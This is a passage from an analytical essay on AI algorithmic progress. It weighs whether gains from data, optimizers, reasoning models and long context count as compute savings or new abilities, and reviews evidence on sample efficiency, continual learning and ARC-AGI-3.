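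Another commenter objected that Amodei was describing the present rate, not the average over seven years. The passage supports that reading, since Amodei contrasts the fourfold rate with the earlier rate of 1.68. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68 to four between 2020 and 2025, the total gain would be a factor of between 100 and 200, far below 3,000 but well above Byrnes's estimate for core algorithms. Byrnes doubts that progress could have sped up so much, because the easiest improvements should have come first. Amodei also knows about methods that Anthropic has never published, and public experiments can't measure how much those methods contribute.

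### How much came from better data

Better data could explain why models with similar designs improved so much. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. By his account, their architectures and training setups are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better because its training data contain huge amounts of material resembling the tasks models are tested on. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge calls this a judgment from experience and offers little detailed evidence. He proposes training old and new designs on both old and new datasets, with the same compute, to find the source of the gains.

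Patel and Han ran a similar experiment in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined seven training recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with public datasets from the same years, and trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, because prediction error depends on the text being predicted. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold.

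Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and from data as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But the gains overlap when measured in compute. The newest recipe with the newest data improved on the 2019 combination by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, which exaggerates progress, as multiplying separate estimates also did in the ablations.

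The results might also look different in large models. Careful filtering helps a small network a lot because it has little capacity to spare for useless text. Large models need so much text that heavy filtering can force developers to repeat the same passages many times. "A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering", which Forethought cites, concludes that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han, however, think their method undervalues better recipes, whose main benefit may have been to stop large training runs from breaking down. They also tested only different selections of public web text, not the expert-written and synthetic data that companies now spend billions on.

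Gundlach interprets similar evidence differently. Karpathy trained a model on educational web pages and matched the smallest GPT-2 on one test with about a tenth as many training tokens. But OpenAI had probably gone through GPT-2's training text about ten times, while Karpathy used each page once. Gundlach guesses that better text alone accounted for a factor of two to four, and that the rest came from knowing how much text to use and not to repeat it. He is more willing to credit data for progress on specialized tests, such as advanced mathematics.

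The effects of better methods and better data are hard to separate. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched the scores of two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test, using about a tenth of the compute. One of Byrnes's commenters took this as evidence of better methods. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books, which could also explain the result. Another commenter argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress, since better algorithms produce it.

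The distinction still matters for what current methods can eventually do. A more efficient learning algorithm should help with almost any task, including ones its designers never considered, while data written for a particular skill mainly improves that skill. Millidge compares the current approach to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists wrote out their knowledge as rules. The need for so much hand-made material suggested to him that models still lack the central learning ability general AI would need, so he came to expect slightly slower progress.

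### Evidence from public training contests

The NanoGPT speedrun provides the most detailed public account of small improvements. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. METR (2026) classified these records and attributed a factor of about 21 to changes it considered shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new software library. Deeper ideas supplied the remaining factor of about 1.5.

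METR also recorded where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted techniques 3-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. Most of the first 20 records brought the program up to date with published research. Later, contestants invented more of their own methods, but each gain was small. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes dozens of failed experiments that preceded a record of 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds.

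In a related contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and a few settings, the company Prime Intellect let AI agents make about 10,000 training runs. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents reduced the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

The contest's most influential invention is Muon, an optimizer that developers of much larger models have since adopted. Even for this well-studied method, researchers disagree about the size of the saving and whether it lasts at scale:

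- *Muon* (2025) reports that it needs about half the compute of AdamW, with a slightly larger saving in bigger models.
- *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) puts the saving at 1.55-fold and finds nearly identical exponents for the two optimizers.
- *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites experiments in which the advantage shrank from about 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion.
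- *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) finds a gain of about 10% for the usual version at 1.2 billion parameters, and 20% to 30% for a modified version whose advantage grows with longer training.

Differences in tuning probably explain part of this disagreement. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examined a proposed refinement of Muon and tuned the older version as carefully as the new one. About 90% of the reported gain then disappeared in small models, but the remainder was real and grew with model size. Published savings may exaggerate how much small improvements contribute, and small experiments can miss improvements that matter in larger models.

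### A quick approach to the ceiling or a long series of small finds

Byrnes mainly wants to know what this history suggests about how a field improves. One view, which he associates with Paul Christiano, is that people working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. In 2018, Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and non-AI software of 2017, could nearly match the best results of 2017 within three years. The opposing view is that there are a great many possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by several orders of magnitude.

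Byrnes leans toward the view that efficiency approaches its ceiling quickly, and thinks language models support it. The small gains from later changes to the transformer are consistent with this view, and so is the speedrun, where most of the improvement came from techniques that others had already developed. But the speedrun also gives some support to the opposing view, because contestants kept finding savings for two years in a program that was already fairly well optimized.

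Byrnes makes an exception for paradigm shifts, in which people start doing something different instead of doing the same thing more efficiently. His conclusion depends heavily on whether the transformer counts as one. If it does, most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed falls outside the comparison, and the remaining improvements are modest enough to suggest that researchers were soon near the limit of efficiency. If the transformer was just a more efficient way to train a language model, the researchers who used LSTMs for years were very far from that limit without knowing it.

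## When an improvement is a saving and when it is a new ability

Whether the transformer was a saving or a new paradigm depends on what LSTMs could have done with more compute. More generally, we can call an improvement a saving if the old method could have reached the same result with an amount of compute that somebody could have paid for. If the old method would have needed more compute than anybody could buy, or would have failed with any amount, the improvement is in practice a new ability.

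The test needs the condition about payment because, without a limit on the budget, every improvement would count as a saving. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution to any problem, given astronomically many attempts. Once the budget is limited, whether an improvement counts as a saving depends on the date, since budgets grow, and on the result to be reached. In Christiano's chess comparison, old programs could reach the standard of 1995 with more hardware but basically couldn't reach the standard of 2015.

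Data can also run out before money does. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* warns that a very large compute-equivalent gain may describe a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text to train a model many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

### Long context windows and human feedback

A context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. The original transformer could in principle handle a window of any length, but long ones took impractical amounts of memory. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2019 redesign fixed this but performed somewhat worse, and later versions recovered most of the lost performance. Another technique, YaRN, lets developers train mostly on short texts and then adapt the model to long ones with little extra training.

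These changes are savings when the context window is only slightly longer, but they amount to a new ability when it holds a large software project. At that length, the old design's cost was finite but probably more than anyone would have paid. A compute-equivalent gain measured on short texts would not reflect this at all.

Training from human feedback is harder to classify. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model's answers more like the ones they prefer. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 that this doesn't necessarily make a model better at difficult problems, partly because people are poor judges of answers and tend to favour long ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which such training changed only a few of the tokens a model writes.

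This suggests that, before training on human feedback, the model could often produce a helpful answer if a user prompted it carefully and tried several times. By that standard, human feedback is a saving. But if we want a model that reliably follows instructions the first time, more pre-training may never produce it, since pre-training only rewards predicting text. So to apply the test, we also have to say whether the old method must reach the result reliably or just occasionally.

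### How reasoning models learn

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known model trained to reason at length before answering. Developers train these reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.

GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

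advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If checking a calculation tends to lead to correct answers, the model will do it more often, without anyone having to show it how to reason.

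However, if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond its ability.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Byrnes doesn't think reasoning models can be described as an efficiency gain, but Epoch AI tried to express their improvement as an equivalent increase in compute. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning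 brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection.

A tenfold increase is affordable, so by this estimate o1 was a saving on those tests. GPT-4.5 provides a rough check, because OpenAI probably trained it with much more compute than GPT-4o but without reasoning training. Its score on Epoch AI's general capability index was about 60% of the way from GPT-4o's to o1's.

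But this comparison leaves out the extra inference compute that reasoning models use. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to separate the two contributions by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model he assumed it was built from. He estimated how much better the new model would do with answers of the same length, and attributed the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

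| Test | Gain at the same length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Harder competition mathematics (Mock AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI attributed about half the gain to each, but it switched off the reasoning mode to measure the effect of training. Even then, the new model wrote about twice as many tokens as the old one.

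The gain that Ord attributes to longer reasoning also depends on training, so his division doesn't imply that the old model could have had most of the improvement just by writing more. One reader asked him whether a model without reinforcement learning would match Grok 4 if it used 100 times the inference compute. Ord replied that reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make productive use of much longer chains of reasoning, up to about 30 times as long in his example. Even after this training, users have to pay for the extra tokens every time.

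A second analysis, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses charts that OpenAI published for o1 and its successor o3. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% this way would take about 10,000 times as much.

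This was still worthwhile while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. If that improves results as much as tripling the length of every answer, a company with many users should clearly choose the extra training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times the pre-training compute, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He concluded in late 2025 that the period of scaling up reinforcement learning with little extra total compute was nearly over.

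Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely with longer outputs but considers the 10,000-fold figure shaky, because it relies on slopes from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes. A better training algorithm can also change the slope. In one study, at much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. The cost of a given result also falls quickly. In April 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer one needed about 5 million and cost roughly a third as much.

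Ord had also pointed out that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. A reader objected that a constant inefficiency would shift the curve sideways without making it flatter, and Ord agreed that it couldn't explain the whole effect. Part of the effect might come from answers getting longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. This would halve the slope, though developers could partly avoid it by limiting the length of answers.

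Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to counting tokens without considering the size of the task. A program that takes a person a week to write should need more tokens than one that takes an hour. If a new model writes the longer program for the same fraction of what a person would charge, it uses more inference compute but is no less competitive with human labour.

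### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew 90% faster in the two years after April 2024 than in the two years before. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that these dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models.

Reasoning models could still be the cause even though the first date comes five months before the release of o1-preview. If the fitted trend line is allowed to bend but not to jump, a sudden jump in September could make the change appear to begin in April. Suppose the index rose 8 points a year, jumped 3 points in September, and then rose 15 points a year. The two straight lines would cross 3/(15 − 8) of a year, or about five months, before the jump.

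Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of AI capabilities. On three of them, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. But other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and developers increased inference compute and reinforcement learning at about the same time. All three measures mainly test programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five tries to write working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

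Reasoning models are the most plausible cause of the acceleration in mathematics and programming. They could be either a saving or a new ability, since a large enough saving would also accelerate progress.

### Whether reasoning training adds abilities

The published results for o1 can't show whether it does more than brute-force search. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that brute-force search can also produce scores that rise steadily with each tenfold increase in compute. A more direct check is to give the original model many attempts and see whether it solves the same problems. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts pass@k.

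Yue and colleagues ran this check on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as attempts increased to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the original was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. Of 25 very hard school-level problems that the original model had solved, 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses didn't explain the result. Since a few hundred attempts are easily feasible, the training looks like a saving by this measure.

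Three later studies also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a model can already do:

- Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or either way at random. After reinforcement learning, the model that knew both strategies learned which to use and solved at least 95% of harder puzzles. Those with one strategy levelled off at about 50% to 60%, and none invented the other.
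- *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on individual mathematical skills but almost none on problems that called for a new strategy.
- Zhang and colleagues let an original model write its own answers, except where its preferred next token differed from that of the version with reinforcement learning. Replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain on contest mathematics, and simply making it begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

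The token experiment also gives some evidence for the other side. Making the original model favour its own most likely answers more strongly did not consistently improve its results on those contest problems, and the few choices that mattered were ones it would rarely have made.

Other researchers have found that training can produce abilities that the original model didn't show even in many attempts. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pre-trained a small model on artificial problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew what it had already seen. Even with 128 attempts, the model solved almost no problems with 15 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations then improved its results on these longer problems. It didn't raise the share of familiar problems that the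 model could solve in 128 attempts, and training on problems that were much too hard didn't work either. This dependence on difficulty explains much of the conflict between earlier studies, since Yue and colleagues used standard tests on which the original models already had a good chance of success.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that a model trained to combine numbers into a target value could handle more numbers and combine its skills in new arrangements. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), reinforcement learning improves individual steps until the model can follow long paths it could not follow before.

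Training can give a model a new ability just by making each step more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so even 1,000 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. For a problem with 100 steps, the original model would need about 10^30 attempts, far more than anyone could run.

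Cai and colleagues show one way for a model to learn to solve problems on which all its attempts fail. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Alternating reinforcement learning with training on a few worked solutions from a teacher raised the share by 9.8 points over the original models, though some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher.

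These studies suggest that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, but only if the model already succeeds sometimes. The experiments used small models and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies use. Epoch AI believes that this training has enabled frontier models to do many of METR's longer tasks that they could not have done before with any amount of inference compute.

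### Whether reasoning models are a paradigm shift

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that no paradigm shift had occurred since Cotra's forecast and that progress could still be measured in effective compute. He had understood Yudkowsky to predict an advance, comparable to the invention of the aeroplane, that nobody could describe as a gain in effective compute. Alexander considers the 2024 change interesting but probably too small to matter in a forecast that spans about twelve orders of magnitude.

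A critic replied that reasoning models are exactly the kind of development Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement therefore came from a new way to use compute, which changed the scaling relationship that Cotra relied on. The critic conceded that this didn't feel quite like the shift from recurrent networks to transformers. Someone else defended Cotra, arguing that inference compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

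The early evidence favours Alexander, because a tenfold gain fits easily within a forecast of steady algorithmic progress. In the discussion of MIRI's estimate, Scher similarly compared reasoning training to the adoption of the transformer, which forecasters already count as algorithmic progress. But the critic is right that training compute alone no longer predicts what a model can do. If Epoch AI is also right about the longer tasks, the tenfold gain applies only to tests that GPT-4o could have passed with a larger budget.

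### The argument from gradual change

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several of the smaller improvements that led to reasoning models. Researchers found that language models did better when prompted to write out intermediate steps. They also sampled many answers and took the most common one, trained separate models to pick out correct solutions, and trained models on their own successful reasoning. Reinforcement learning combined these ideas by generating many attempts, checking them and making the successful ones more likely.

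Now suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for any given result threefold every year for 20 years. Each year's methods could match the next year's with three times the compute, so every step is a saving. Over the 20 years, the savings multiply to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. If the final system takes 10^27 FLOP to train, the original methods would need about 3.5 × 10^36 FLOP, far more than anyone could afford to buy. Someone who looks at each step can say that the original methods sufficed and only needed to become more efficient, while someone who compares the first year with the last can say of the same history that new methods were necessary.

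A system can be out of reach for the methods of 2020 even if no single invention since then made it possible. Two forecasters may therefore expect the same systems at the same time but disagree about whether "current methods" suffice, only because they have different budgets or different years' methods in mind.

The example doesn't show that the real path to transformative AI consists only of savings. It assumes that every old method could match its successor with some finite amount of compute. A smoothly rising capability index can't confirm this, because it can combine large savings on some tasks with new abilities on others. The argument also doesn't establish how many steps remain or how long they will take. Even if every past improvement was a saving, the next one might require progress on a task where current methods fail at every scale, as reinforcement learning does when no attempt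 ever succeeds. To find out, researchers have to test particular abilities and see whether performance improves with more compute or stays near zero.

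## The abilities said to be missing from current methods

Critics think current methods will lack several abilities at any affordable scale: learning from little data, learning after training ends, handling unfamiliar problems, and understanding the physical world. If a gap shrinks with more compute or modest improvements, it is probably a difference of degree rather than kind. Critics made most of these claims in 2025 or earlier, so results from 2026 test several of them.

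### Learning from little data

BabyLM, an annual contest in training language models on limited text, allows up to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by about age 12. That is about 133 million tokens, since English text averages about four tokens for every three words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, about 110,000 times as many.

This ratio compares learners that end up knowing very different things. Language models can explain tax law in several languages, which no 12-year-old can do. The gap is much smaller for grammar and basic comprehension. The winning design in the first BabyLM contest, held in 2023, scored higher on the contest's own tests than models trained on trillions of words. Current methods apparently don't need trillions of tokens to learn a language, though they do need them to acquire broad knowledge.

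Children also receive far more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two million bytes per second through the optic nerves, or about 10^14 bytes in total. That is somewhat more than the text used to train Llama 3.1. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak without sight, so comparing raw bytes probably understates how efficiently children learn.

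Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize much worse than people, and that he considers this their most fundamental weakness. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but more extreme.

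A defender of current methods can answer that a newborn's brain isn't a blank network. Amodei, in his own interview with Patel, placed pre-training somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. If he is right, comparing pre-training with childhood alone is unfair. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people see and move so well. But people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, and those are much too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning, not just a better starting point.

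Progress in compute efficiency doesn't necessarily close this gap. Larger networks learn more from each token but require more compute to process it. A developer with plenty of text can therefore get better results from the same compute by training a smaller network on more data. DeepMind did this with Chinchilla, which outperformed the earlier Gopher with about the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times as much text.

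Developers had little reason to use text sparingly while it was plentiful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that the supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. They therefore asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited.

They gave every model the same 200 million tokens, about one and a half times the BabyLM allowance. The standard recipe soon stopped working. When they repeated the text too many times or made the network too large, it began to memorize the training text and predicted new text less well. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Two old techniques helped:

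- **Weight decay** pulls every parameter toward zero during training, which discourages memorization. The best setting for the largest networks was over 30 times the usual one. With it, the error fell steadily as the networks grew, toward a limit of 3.43.
- **Ensembles** are groups of networks that researchers train separately and whose predictions they then average. A group of three networks, each with 300 million parameters, did better than 3.43, which was the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that each network happens to pick up different features of the text.

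The researchers estimate that training on 200 million tokens with both techniques works as well as training on about a billion with the standard recipe, a 5.17-fold saving in data. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat the default method trained on 73 billion. Users don't need to run the whole ensemble, since a single network an eighth of its size kept 83% of the benefit.

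Kim and colleagues predict that the saving will persist with larger datasets. Even if a fivefold saving applied to Llama 3.1, the model would still need about 20,000 times as many words as a child hears. But simple techniques and extra compute replaced a good deal of data, so the gap seems to be at least partly a matter of degree.

Whether this counts as a gain in efficiency or a new ability depends on whether anybody can get more data. On the same fixed text, the standard recipe could not have matched the ensembles, however much compute it used. Developers can get more general English text, up to a point, but there may be very little data on the skills needed to run one particular company.

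### Learning after training ends

A language model's parameters normally stop changing before its developer releases it. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues that people learn continuously from experience, whereas language models get their abilities from patterns in their training text and "don't really learn".

Patel's version, from a 2025 essay, is more practical. He imagines teaching children the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, writing down what went wrong, and handing the instructions to another child who has never played. He argues that no instructions would be good enough, and thinks users of language models are in the teacher's position. In his view, human employees are useful mainly because they learn a job's context and correct their own mistakes over months, and he couldn't get models to do this.

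Sutton raised a more fundamental objection when he told Patel in 2025 that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He argued that because the model has no goal, no outcome can show it that it acted wrongly. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers partly meets this objection, because it gives the model a goal and feedback. But the developer chooses the problems, and the training ends before the model starts working for a user.

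Gradient descent works badly for continuing to train a released model on whatever it encounters. Adjusting the parameters for a new task tends to overwrite what the network learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Networks can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed this in a 2024 paper in *Nature* by training networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks. In one version, accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers.

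They also found that continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values let the networks go on learning. So Sutton's own research suggests that overcoming at least one obstacle to continual learning requires only a modest change to gradient descent, though the experiments used networks far smaller than a language model.

Developers have mostly taken a different route: they leave the parameters unchanged and let the model keep notes or its earlier reasoning in its context window. This can greatly improve scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the test software discarded its reasoning after every move, and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarize older material when space ran short.

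Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, made good use of its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans. When it could also write and run code, it wrote software for a maze game that first handled navigation, then the rules of combat, then the movements of patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened in the game. This looks a lot like learning from experience, even though the model's parameters didn't change.

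However, Patel wants a model that gets better at a job by doing it for six months, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for that because its games are much shorter. The gap in learning within a single project now looks like one of degree. I know of no result that shows whether learning over months requires models to change their parameters as they work or only to keep better notes.

### Handling unfamiliar problems

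François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, accordingly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

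Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Scaling up pre-training barely improved scores on these puzzles. Even in March 2026, the newest models did poorly on the first version if they had to answer without reasoning. Reasoning models, beginning with o1 and o3, made rapid progress on both versions. This is one of the clearest cases of progress coming from a change of method rather than more of the old one.

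ARC Prize (2025) considered the arrival of reasoning systems as important as the invention of language models, but still thought that AGI would need new ideas. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal of each game by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

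(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing.

People with no prior knowledge solved every game, and no leading model reached 1%. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement was very rapid:

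| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also reports that the best entry in the contest for the second version scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

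The number of actions GPT-6 Astra took is more informative than its score. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it solved. With its provider's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This refutes the prediction that current methods could never learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person.

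There are still reasons for caution. Counting actions leaves out everything the model learned before the game began, which should count under Chollet's definition. Developers also knew the test's format by the summer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic might have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, and cites a private test called Witness, on which the model improved much less. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game built from common mechanics, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

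Narrow systems can also do fairly well on the grid puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that fit the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of the second version and cost $0.000035 per puzzle. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69%. Neither system can do much else, so a moderate score is weak evidence of generality.

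ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and it had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will require players to come up with new ideas. If people keep designing tests that humans find easy and models find hard, that is evidence of a remaining difference, even if one could accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts. Models scored below 1% on the third version for only a few months, though, so the difference may be getting harder to find.

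### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes thinks the missing piece is a learning algorithm that every human brain runs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, he describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random and learns to handle vision, language, movement and reasoning. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, and there are dozens of conflicting theories about what each unit does.

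Byrnes argues that the brain's design must be simple enough to fit in a small genome. Not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet the same human brain design has produced farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to life on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a fairly simple, general learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered.

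In discussing the essay, Byrnes used the example of running a restaurant. Human owners start and figure it out as they go, whereas people who expect current methods to suffice usually propose collecting emails and files from many successful owners, or building a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. His larger example is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, which he thinks language models will never do.

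He guesses that the brain's algorithm could train a human-level system on a single consumer graphics card, with about a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. He bases this on his opinions about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the essay.

The cortex proves that some physical system can learn as efficiently as a person, but gradient descent on large networks might still achieve the same effects less efficiently, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Byrnes thinks language models will never achieve them, but says explicitly that he won't argue for that part of his view. That claim matters most for this dispute, and it has the least argument behind it.

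Readers of the essay raised other objections:

- The cortex may do roughly what a transformer does, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. The main differences would then lie in other parts of the brain, and developers might need to add something to a language model instead of replacing it.
- Several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly surpassing it, which suggests that they are all near some common limit. Another reader replied that the limit might belong to the general approach they share.
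- If a much better algorithm existed, somebody would probably have found it. Byrnes had answered this in advance with examples of simple ideas that took surprisingly long to arrive, such as wheels on suitcases.

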